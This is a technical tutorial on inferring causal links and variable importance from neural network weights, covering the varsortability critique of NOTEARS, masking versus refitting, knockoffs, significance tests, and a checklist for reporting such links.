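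Rescaling can also give the wrong direction a lower squared error when the functions are curved. If $x_2$ is any function of $x_1$ plus noise, and we divide $x_2$ by a larger and larger number, the total error for the true direction approaches the variance of $x_1$. The total for the reverse direction approaches the error in predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$. If $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$ at all, the reverse direction eventually has the lower total. A network trained on squared error has the same problem, even when the curve makes the graph identifiable.

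A score that adds up the logarithms of the error variances doesn't depend on units. In the example, this score is $\log 1 + \log 1 = 0$ for the true direction and $\log 2 + \log 0.5 = 0$ for the reverse. The two directions tie at every scale, which is the correct result for linear Gaussian data with unknown noise variances.

### Benchmarks in which variance reveals the order

NOTEARS had recovered simulated graphs very well. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald argue in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the simulations made this easy. Each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. In the usual simulations, the true weights lie between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and two-thirds of them exceed 1. A weight above 1 is enough to make an effect more variable than its cause, unless other paths between them interfere.

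Reisach and colleagues measure this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with less variance to one with more. It is 0.5 when variance carries no information about the causal order and 1 when sorting by variance gives a correct order. In their simulated linear graphs, it averaged above 0.94.

A deliberately simple method sorts the variables by variance and uses a lasso to regress each one on those before it. It did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. Once the variables were standardised, it did no better than with a random ordering, and NOTEARS and the equal-noise version of GOLEM also did far worse than before.

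Reisach and colleagues explain that training starts with all weights at zero, and the early steps strengthen links into variables with a large unexplained variance because those links reduce the error most. Once the link in one direction is stronger, the penalty on cycles tends to eliminate the link in the other. They call the importance of these first steps a conjecture.

Variance is also informative about causal order in simulations with nonlinear relationships, like those Zheng and colleagues used for their networks. Reisach and colleagues measured the structural intervention distance (SID), the number of ordered pairs of variables for which a graph would give a wrong answer about the effect of an intervention. For sparse random graphs, sorting by variance and linking every variable to all later ones gave an average SID of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

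Standardising doesn't remove every trace of the causal order. In a chain where every weight and noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Standardising makes them all 1, but the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, so they still increase from causes to effects. Real data may contain no such pattern. On the protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance.

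### The reply from Ng, Huang and Zhang

Ng and colleagues dispute that high varsortability explains the good results. They give an example with three variables in which variance increases along the causal order, yet least squares prefers a wrong graph. Renaming their variables, it is

$$b = \tfrac12 a + e, \qquad c = a + \tfrac12 b + n,$$

where $a$ and $n$ have variance ½ and $e$ has variance 1. The true graph has a total error of ½ + 1 + ½ = 2. Reversing the link between $b$ and $c$ gives ½ + ¾ + ⅔ ≈ 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS and GOLEM returned the wrong graph every time.

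The alternative explanation is unequal noise. Least squares provably finds the true linear graph when all noise variances are equal or nearly equal. Standardising the variables makes the noise variances unequal, changing them from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.5 in the two-variable example. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and an average of four links at each variable, the largest noise variance after standardising was about 2,000 times the smallest.

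Standardising doesn't easily separate the two explanations, because it removes the order of the variances and also makes the noise unequal. The three-variable example proves that high varsortability isn't sufficient for success, but it doesn't show that variance was unimportant in the earlier benchmarks. Both explanations lead to the same warning about units.

GOLEM-NV, a version of GOLEM, should in principle handle unequal noise variances because it allows a different one for each variable. Ng and colleagues tested it on graphs with 50 variables and 50 links, using a million samples. Varsortability was 0.97, and the largest noise variance was only twice the smallest. They compared GOLEM-NV with the PC algorithm, which tests pairs of variables for conditional independence and leaves a link undirected when the data can't determine its direction.

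The structural Hamming distance (SHD) was 120 for GOLEM-NV and 1.6 for the PC algorithm. An empty graph would have had an SHD of 50. Since sampling noise was negligible, Ng and colleagues suspect that GOLEM-NV reached poor local solutions. When they started it from the result of FGES, a greedy search over graphs, it did nearly as well as FGES and the PC algorithm. Its failure without that starting point therefore seems to come from the search and not from the score it optimizes.

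More data and newer search strategies didn't help. In a test with a larger difference in noise variances, five such strategies stayed above a distance of 70 even with a million samples, while the PC algorithm reached 6.0.

### When other assumptions fail

Yi and colleagues compared twelve methods under eight violations of the usual assumptions, in more than 70,000 runs. The table gives average SHDs for graphs with 10 variables and 20 links, from 2,000 samples. CAM fits a sum of one-input curves for each variable. The curved data also consist of such sums, which favours CAM. The last row gives results for NOTEARS, a linear method, on curved data and for the two methods for curves on linear data.

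| Violation | NOTEARS, linear data | PC, linear data | Network version, curved data | CAM, curved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 | 17.0 | 10.4 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Samples that depend on earlier samples | 12.2 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Noise variance differs between two halves | 5.5 | 13.8 | 16.4 | 13.8 |
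| Effects that cancel | 2.7 | 13.9 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| Standardised variables | 18.0 | 12.4 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Values missing at random | 2.3 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Wrong type of function | 19.0 | 17.1 | 5.9 | 17.8 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that NOTEARS and related methods are robust to everything except changes of scale. On linear data, NOTEARS does have a lower distance than the PC algorithm in seven of the nine rows. The network version is also much better than CAM on linear data, so it suits someone who doesn't know what kind of function to expect.

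CAM loses its advantage on curved data when the functions come from random neural networks instead of sums of curves, except on standardised variables. In that setting, the network version had a distance of 11.7 with hidden common causes, compared with 16.6 for CAM (lower is better). With values missing at random, the network version had 9.0 and CAM had 13.2. On standardised variables, CAM had 12.4 and the network version had 18.2.

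Robustness here means doing well compared with other methods. An empty graph would have a distance of 20, so a distance of 17 with hidden common causes is only a small improvement. On linear data, hidden common causes raised the distance of NOTEARS from 1.5 to 8.5, and none of the twelve methods allows for them.

Standardising damaged the causal order even more than the SHD indicates. It raised the SID of NOTEARS from 1.8 to 60.5, close to the 64.0 of random graphs. Yi and colleagues, like Ng and colleagues, attribute several of the results to the noise variances. Measurement error proportional to each variable's variance makes the noise variances unequal, whereas deleting rows with missing values leaves them equal. Yi and colleagues also cite newer work showing that a suitable loss can make linear methods of this kind independent of scale.

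Yi and colleagues gave each method the settings that worked best on each data set, which makes the methods look better than they would in real use. Choosing settings this way requires knowing the true graph, and nobody knows it for real data. On the linear data without violations, sorting by variance had a distance of 11.2, far worse than the 1.5 of NOTEARS. The tuning may explain part of the difference between this result and those of Reisach and colleagues.

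### An example from heart failure

In *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) applied the network version to the records of 7,333 patients, of whom 4,799 had heart failure. They read the column norms as causal strengths. The method classified 12 of the 33 clinical variables as causes of heart failure, led by age, body weight and blood glucose, and another 11 as effects, led by blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function.

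Hou and colleagues used methods that need a continuous outcome, but a diagnosis is yes or no. So they first trained another network to predict the diagnosis from the same 33 variables. They then removed the patients it misclassified and used the network's score in place of the diagnosis.

The arrows are hard to interpret because the score is calculated from the clinical variables, including urea nitrogen. Changing the score can't change anyone's urea nitrogen. An arrow from the score to urea nitrogen is therefore wrong, even if heart failure does raise urea nitrogen, because the method analysed the score and not the diagnosis. Replacing the diagnosis with a formula also removes the independent noise that the identifiability results depend on.

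Hou and colleagues compared the network version with DirectLiNGAM, a linear method that uses non-Gaussian noise to find causal directions. DirectLiNGAM made age an effect of heart failure, which is impossible. The network version got this direction right, and they took this as a sign that it is more reliable. This is some evidence, but guessing would get the direction right half the time.

They also ranked the variables by their importance in a standard prediction model built from decision trees. The ranking correlated at 0.89 with the strengths of the supposed causes and at 0.90 with those of the supposed effects. A variable's importance for prediction therefore did not show whether it was a cause or an effect. This agrees with the infection example, where exposure and temperature had the same weight.

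### How strong a hidden driver would have to be

Since no recording includes everything, a researcher can ask how strong a missing common cause would have to be to create a particular link. Alexandre and Finc calculate this for each link in their linear models of brain and body signals:

1. Subtract the source's fitted contribution from the target, which removes the link.
2. Add a simulated driver that reaches the source first and the target 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds later.
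3. Fit the model again and find the weakest driver that brings back a link of the original size.
4. Repeat this for 20 kinds of driver and keep the lowest strength.

The link's robustness value is the share of the variance that a common driver accounts for in the source or in the target, whichever is larger. A value of 0.05 means that a driver responsible for at most 5% of the variance in either variable could have produced the link.

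In the simulations, the method found 265 true links and 36 false ones that came from a hidden driver. The robustness value separated the true links from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Link size, measured as the share of the remaining error the link explained, had an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Slow hidden drivers can create large links while contributing little variance. In the simulations with a strong hidden driver, every false link was larger than every true one, so raising the cut-off for size would have removed the true links first.

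The value is easier to interpret when compared with the strength of a known driver. Alexandre and Finc divide it by breathing's strength as a driver, since breathing affects both the heart and the brain. In the simulations, a driver weaker than breathing could explain 56% of the false links but only 4% of the true ones.

They then looked in real recordings for links between brain and heart that were present whether or not the model included breathing. A hidden driver no stronger than breathing could have produced 49% of these links during sleep, and 94% and 79% in two data sets from people who were awake. These links may still be real, but the recordings alone are weak evidence for them.

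A high robustness value is less informative than a low one, because a kind of driver outside the 20 might explain the link at a lower strength. In one simulation, a hidden driver that changed the strength of a rhythm created a false link that looked as robust as the true ones. Applying the procedure to a network would also require retraining it for every driver and every strength tested, but this might be practical for the few links that matter most.

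Interventions give more direct evidence. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* compares recordings from several environments, some of which alter particular links. If a drug blocks the effect of one series on another, that link's weight should fall in the recordings with the drug. For linear systems, the paper shows that such a change can certify the link even if we don't know in advance which environments altered it. The change must be large and occur in at least one environment but fewer than half.

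Even random disturbances can help in estimating how neurons affect one another. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, simulated circuits of 12 neurons driven by internal rhythms and estimated the connection weights from their activity. With at least two-thirds of the neurons recorded and no outside stimulation, the error was above 4, compared with about 0.54 for guessing, because the rhythms moved the neurons together and their separate effects couldn't be estimated from the data. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03. Strong stimulation made the estimates worse again, and it also disrupts the natural activity the experimenter wants to study.

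## Testing a dependence read from the weights

Suppose a trained network has non-zero weight columns for several of its 20 inputs, and a researcher wants to know which of those columns reflect a real dependence. The table lists five checks, ordered from least to most effort.

| Check | Networks to train | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask an input in the trained network | none | this network uses the input |
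| Repeat the training from new starting weights | about 10 | the weight doesn't depend on one particular start |
| Add shuffled copies of the inputs | 1 to 10 | the input gets more weight than chance gives to an unrelated one |
| Refit without each input | 20 | the input improves predictions that already use the others |
| Simulate data with known links | hundreds | the whole procedure can find links of this kind |

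None of them tests whether the input causes the target. That takes an intervention, or assumptions about which variables are missing from the data.

### Masking an input

Masking an input means replacing its value in every held-out observation with its average, then measuring the network's prediction error again without retraining. This takes seconds. It also accounts for the later layers, so the error doesn't change if the input's paths cancel or its hidden units never switch on.

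In the smoking example, the best prediction of lung damage $s$ from the questionnaire, $x_1 = s + e_1$, and the finger staining, $x_2 = s + e_2$, was $\tfrac13x_1 + \tfrac13x_2$. Its expected squared error is 0.333. Masking $x_2$ leaves $\tfrac13x_1 = \tfrac13s + \tfrac13e_1$, with an error of

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 = 0.556.$$

So the network uses finger staining. But the increase of 0.222 is specific to this network, and a network trained without $x_2$ would have different weights.

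Replacing an input with its average can also mislead when the input's effect is curved. If the target is $x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, a perfect network with $x$ masked at its average, 0, always predicts 0, and its mean squared error is 0.2. Always predicting the average of the target, ⅓, would give an error of 0.089. Masking therefore more than doubles the apparent importance of $x$ here, even though no other input is involved.

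### Repeating the training

Retraining on the same data from new starting weights shows how much a selection depends on those weights. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, ranked inputs by the value of λ at which each input's first-layer weights become zero, and found that the selected inputs varied slightly between runs. They therefore trained ten times and kept the inputs selected in at least half of the runs. Training 20 or 50 times gave almost the same results.

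In six simulations with yes-or-no targets, the method found between 22% and 60% of the relevant inputs without this vote and between 45% and 100% with it. The vote helped less in a version of the method that also uses the later weights, where it lowered the share found in four of the six simulations, in one case from 94% to 48%. Liao and colleagues point out that a vote can remove weak but relevant inputs that only some of the runs select.

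All the runs use the same data, so a chance correlation can win every vote. Stability selection gives some protection against that.

### Adding shuffled copies

Even an unrelated input usually gets some weight, because it correlates with the target by chance. To measure this effect, one can add a copy of each input with its values shuffled among the observations, then train the network again. Each copy has the same values as the original but is related to the target only by chance. If the norm of an input's weight column is no larger than those of the copies, its weights are not evidence of dependence.

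Shuffled copies of an input can give a test of that input an exact error rate. The test adds 19 separately shuffled copies and ranks all 20 weight columns by norm. If the observations are independent and the input is unrelated to everything else, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it comes first 5% of the time. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) similarly uses added noise inputs to set an unknown constant in its test.

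Shuffling also destroys the correlations between inputs, which can make the check too lenient. In Zhao and Yu's example, the irrelevant input $x_3$ had a lasso weight of 1.5 at λ = 0.5. A shuffled copy would get a weight of zero, so $x_3$ would easily pass the check.

Shuffling the individual time points of a time series also removes the slow drift that makes unrelated series correlate by chance. In the earlier example of two slowly drifting series, shuffling one would reduce the standard deviation of their chance correlation from 0.28 to 0.06. Shifting the whole copy by a large random number of time steps is better because it keeps the drift but breaks the alignment with the target.

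### Refitting without the input

To find out whether the data support a link, train a second network without the input and compare the two on held-out data. This is Granger's comparison of errors. In the smoking example, the results are:

| Inputs available | Error after refitting | Error after masking |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| questionnaire only | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| neither | 1 | 1 |

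Refitting without finger staining raises the questionnaire's weight from ⅓ to ½, which recovers part of the lost information. The masked network keeps the weight of ⅓, which is right only when both inputs are present. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, give the general formulas for a linear model in which input $j$ has the weight $\beta_j$:

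$$\text{masking: } \beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j), \qquad \text{refitting: } \beta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j \mid \text{other inputs}).$$

Masking finger staining raises the error by $\tfrac19 \times 2 = 0.222$, while refitting without it raises the error by $\tfrac19 \times 1.5 = 0.167$. The two increases are equal when the inputs are uncorrelated, and the gap grows with the correlation. If a data set contains the same temperature twice, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the copies, masking either copy raises the error, but refitting without it does not.

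Masking a suppressor can give a much larger error than refitting the model without it. In the two-sensor example, refitting a linear model without the distractor sensor gives an error of 0.8. Masking that sensor instead gives an error of 4, which is worse than ignoring both sensors and always predicting zero.

Refitting without one input at a time has the opposite weakness when inputs share information. Leaving out either the questionnaire or finger staining worsens the fit by 0.167, but leaving out both worsens it by 0.667, twice the sum of the separate effects. With ten equally noisy indicators of smoking, leaving out any one worsens the fit by only 0.009, so a researcher who removed every input with a small individual effect would remove all ten and worsen the fit by 0.909.

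*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) mentions Shapley values as a remedy. Finger staining adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.167 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.333. The two inputs' values add up to the full 0.667. But Shapley values also assign importance to irrelevant inputs. If $y = x_1$ and an irrelevant $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, then $x_2$ gets 0.405 of the explained variance. Shapley values also take a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and it is often enough to refit without each input and then without each correlated group.

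Some methods refit the network with less computation. Sun and Raskutti mask the input, start from the trained weights and continue training for a few steps. In the smoking example, three gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 reduce the error from 0.556 to 0.503. Gao and colleagues replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its weights and find the adjustment for each missing input by solving one penalised linear problem. In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) extend this approximation to yes-or-no targets and prove that the approximation error shrinks faster than the sampling error, which a valid significance test requires.

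### One joint network with series masked

Sultan and Ombao avoid refitting altogether. They train their joint network with weight decay and dropout instead of a sparsity penalty. To score the link from series $i$ to series $j$, they keep dropout on after training and proceed as follows:

1. Predict series $j$ on held-out data from the past of all the series, with a random set of hidden units switched off.
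2. Predict it again with the same units off and the past of series $i$ set to zero.
3. Repeat this with many random sets of units.
4. Take the share of repeats in which the error was lower with series $i$ than without it.

In the three-series simulation described earlier, the AUROC was 1.00 for both a fork (one series drives two) and a collider (two drive one). For a chain, it was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

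Each result is an average over three data sets. Three series have only six possible links between them, so one badly ranked link changes the AUROC a lot. The figures for the chain could come from two data sets with perfect rankings and one with an AUROC of about 0.63.

Sultan and Ombao list GVAR, the component-wise networks of Tank and colleagues, and three other methods for comparison, but their table for these three structures includes only the new method, so it doesn't show whether a joint network finds the links better or worse than sparse input weights do. They also tested a linear system, averaging over four runs, and a 20-variable Lorenz system, averaging over two. They conclude that a well-regularised network can learn the links without a sparsity penalty. Tank and colleagues had found that retraining an unpenalised recurrent network with each series left out in turn did no better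 than guessing, so the regularisation probably matters a great deal.

Masking without refitting has the same problem here as before. In a joint network for the smoking data, masking would give a loss of 0.222 for finger staining because the other weights can't adjust. Setting a series to zero is also a poor choice unless its average is zero.

Two of the three training schemes that Sultan and Ombao compare reduce the first problem by also dropping random input series during training, so that the network learns to predict without them. If a linear model of the smoking data minimises the sum of the error with both inputs and the error with one missing, the best weights are 0.375, and the errors are 0.344 with both inputs and 0.531 with one. The loss from masking is now 0.188, closer to the 0.167 from refitting, but predictions are slightly worse when nothing is missing.

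The score is not a probability that the link exists, because the repeats all use the same trained weights and the same held-out data and differ only in which hidden units are off. A series that happens to be slightly useful in those data can therefore score close to 1.

### Simulating data with known links

Simulation tests the whole procedure, including the choice of λ and the cut-off. One way is to set the columns of some links in the fitted network to zero and generate new series from it, with noise like the network's prediction errors. The new data should have the same length, sampling rate and gaps as the real recording. Running the full analysis on many such data sets shows how often it finds a link of a given strength and how often it reports one that isn't there. Hiding one of the simulated series from the analysis shows how many false links a missing driver can create.

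Good results on a standard benchmark are weak evidence that a method will work on other data. The Jacobian penalty of Zhou and colleagues had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the Lorenz-96 equations but at most 0.68 on the DREAM3 gene networks.

A simulation can reveal a method's failure only if the simulated data include the conditions that cause it. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on generated images in which some pixels contained a class signal and others, called suppressors, contained only a distractor. Most of the importance methods they tested, including those that shuffle inputs, could not separate the informative pixels from the suppressors. Simulated images with independent pixels would not have exposed this failure. Data generated from a fitted network also favour networks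 of the same kind, so repeating the simulation with a different type of model is a useful check.

### Significance tests for a single input

A held-out loss of 0.01 could reflect a real dependence or chance. The most direct test is whether all the weights from an input to the hidden layer are zero. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) does this with a Wald test, which compares the estimated weights with their estimated uncertainty. The test works only if the data determine the weights. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the error, and the usual formula for their uncertainty is no longer valid.

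Horel and Giesecke test the network's fitted function instead of its weights. Their statistic is the squared slope of the output with respect to the input, averaged over the data. They derive how large it would be by chance in large samples if the true function didn't depend on that input. The test requires no refitting, but the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid-like units.

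They simulated 250 data sets of 100,000 observations from

$$y = 8 + x_1^2 + x_2x_3 + \cos x_4 + e^{x_5x_6} + 0.1x_7 + \varepsilon,$$

with an eighth input that has no effect. The test detected all seven relevant inputs every time, whereas a standard test in a linear model reliably detected only $x_7$. The result for the eighth input depended on how they calculated the chance distribution. At a nominal error rate of 5%, one method called the irrelevant input significant in 35% of the data sets and the other never did.

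The slopes also rank inputs differently from refitting. The slope statistic was largest for $x_1$, at 1.31, while refitting gave the largest losses for $x_5$ and $x_6$, at 0.130 compared with 0.089 for $x_1$. Both rankings are right, because the curve $x_1^2$ is steep near $-1$ and $1$ but accounts for less of the variation in $y$.

*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) also uses slopes, but estimates the chance distribution by shuffling the data. It has one test for any association between an input and the output and another for a non-linear one.

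### Importance that doesn't depend on the network

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines importance as a property of the data's distribution. The importance of an input or group of inputs is the best predictive performance achievable with all the inputs minus the best achievable without that input or group. Performance can mean the share of variance explained, the classification accuracy or the AUROC. In the smoking example, the share of variance explained falls from 0.667 to 0.5 without finger staining, so the importance of staining is 0.167. Networks are used only to estimate the two best predictions.

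They recommend cross-fitting, which means dividing the data into parts, training on all but one, measuring performance on the part left out, and averaging the results after each part has been left out once. If the true importance is above zero and the networks approach the best predictions fast enough, cross-fitting gives a valid confidence interval for the importance in large samples.

Testing whether the importance is exactly zero is harder. If an input is useless, the networks with and without it make almost identical predictions. The difference between their errors and the estimated standard error of that difference then both shrink towards zero, so their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. Williamson and colleagues solve this by measuring the two networks' performance on separate halves of the data.

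The solution makes the test less sensitive. With 200 observations and ideal predictions in the smoking example, the loss of 0.167 is about 4.5 standard errors if both measurements use all the observations, but only 2 if each uses half.

They also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds some minimum that matters in practice, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial importance statistically significant. For example, Horel and Giesecke's test found 64 of 68 variables significant in data on 76,247 house sales.

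### Knockoff inputs

Testing many links one by one reports many false ones. If 320 of 400 possible links are absent, tests at the 5% level will report about 16 of them as present. Knockoffs instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those reported.

A knockoff is an artificial variable paired with an input. Unlike a shuffled copy, it has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original. More exactly, swapping any inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. The researcher constructs the knockoffs without using the target, so they add no information about it. In Zhao and Yu's example, the knockoff of $x_3$ also has a correlation of ⅔ with each relevant input, so the lasso is as likely to favour the knockoff as $x_3$.

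After training with both sets of inputs, compute a difference $W_j$ between the importance of input $j$ and that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant input, positive and negative values are equally likely, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of false inputs among the large positive ones. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, select the inputs with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

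$$\frac{1 + \text{number of inputs with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of inputs with } W_j \ge t} \le q.$$

If 40 inputs score at least $t$ above their knockoffs and 3 score at least $t$ below, the ratio is $(1 + 3)/40 = 0.1$. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either at least ten inputs at $q = 0.1$ or none, so it is of little use for a target with three causes.

In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) first fed inputs and knockoffs into an ordinary network, which often detected almost nothing. They then added a layer in which each input and its knockoff share one unit and start with equal weights, so that the two compete directly. The importance of each is its weight into this unit times the product of the later weight matrices.

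The table shows results for 1,000 observations in which the target was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten inputs, plus noise. The limit on the false discovery rate was 0.2.

| Inputs | DeepPINK: false discovery rate | DeepPINK: relevant inputs found | Ordinary network: false discovery rate | Ordinary network: relevant inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.17 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
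| 1,000 | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 31% |

On real HIV drug-resistance data, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations for one drug, and all 18 were on an independent list of mutations associated with treatment by that class of drugs.

The simulated targets may suit DeepPINK's measure of importance. The measure uses a product of weight matrices, which is a signed sum over paths through the network, like the connection-weight score. That score is zero for a network that computes $|x|$, even though the output depends on $x$. The cube of a weighted sum always rises or always falls with each input, so a test on such targets couldn't reveal this failure.

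Knockoffs also work poorly when two inputs are nearly copies of each other. For two standardised Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the standard construction can make each knockoff uncorrelated with its original. At a correlation of 0.99, each knockoff must have a correlation of 0.98 with its original, which makes them hard to tell apart.

The guarantee assumes independent observations and a known distribution of the inputs. Lu and colleagues treat the inputs as Gaussian and estimate their correlations from the data. In newer simulations by Liao and colleagues, the false discovery rate sometimes exceeded its limit of 0.1 when the inputs were skewed. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) addresses the same problem with an importance measure whose theory follows Williamson and colleagues.

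### Why every such test needs assumptions

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that a test of conditional dependence needs assumptions when the variable it conditions on is continuous. Suppose a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which $x$ and $y$ are independent given $z$. Then it detects any true dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random in 5% of cases.

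Suppose, for example, that heart rate helps to predict blood pressure even when respiration is known. Someone could object that the digits of respiration after the tenth decimal place encode the heart rate. Respiration would then already contain everything that heart rate adds, and no finite data set could rule out every such code. We reject the objection as absurd, but in doing so we make an assumption about how the variables are related.

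The result doesn't apply to marginal dependence, which a researcher can test by shuffling one of the variables. It also doesn't apply when $z$ takes only a few values, because the researcher can test for dependence separately at each value. Valid tests also exist when the distribution of $x$ given $z$ is known, which is why knockoffs can work. The other tests described here assume that the true function is smooth or that the networks learn it fast enough.

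Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easier to judge. They predict $x$ from $z$ and $y$ from $z$ with any suitable method, multiply the two prediction errors for each observation, and test whether the average product is zero. The false-alarm rate is correct in large samples if the two predictions are good enough, which roughly means that the product of their excess squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$.

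For finger staining and lung damage given the questionnaire, the product of the errors has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so with 100 observations the average is about five standard errors from zero. But the test misses the dependence in $y = x^2$ when $x$ is symmetric around zero and independent of $z$, because the errors are then uncorrelated.

### What to report

A report of links read from input weights should state:

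1. which kind of dependence it claims, and which other variables the network received;
2. the sampling rate, the maximum lag, the scaling and any interpolation;
3. the network, the loss and the penalty, and how the researcher chose λ and the cut-off;
4. how many times the researcher trained the network, on which parts of the data, and how often each link appeared;
5. the held-out error with and without each reported input, after refitting, and the same for groups of correlated inputs;
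6. any significance test, its assumptions and the number of links tested;
7. how many true and false links the same procedure found in simulated data of the same size;
8. which unrecorded variables could have produced the links, and which intervention would test them.
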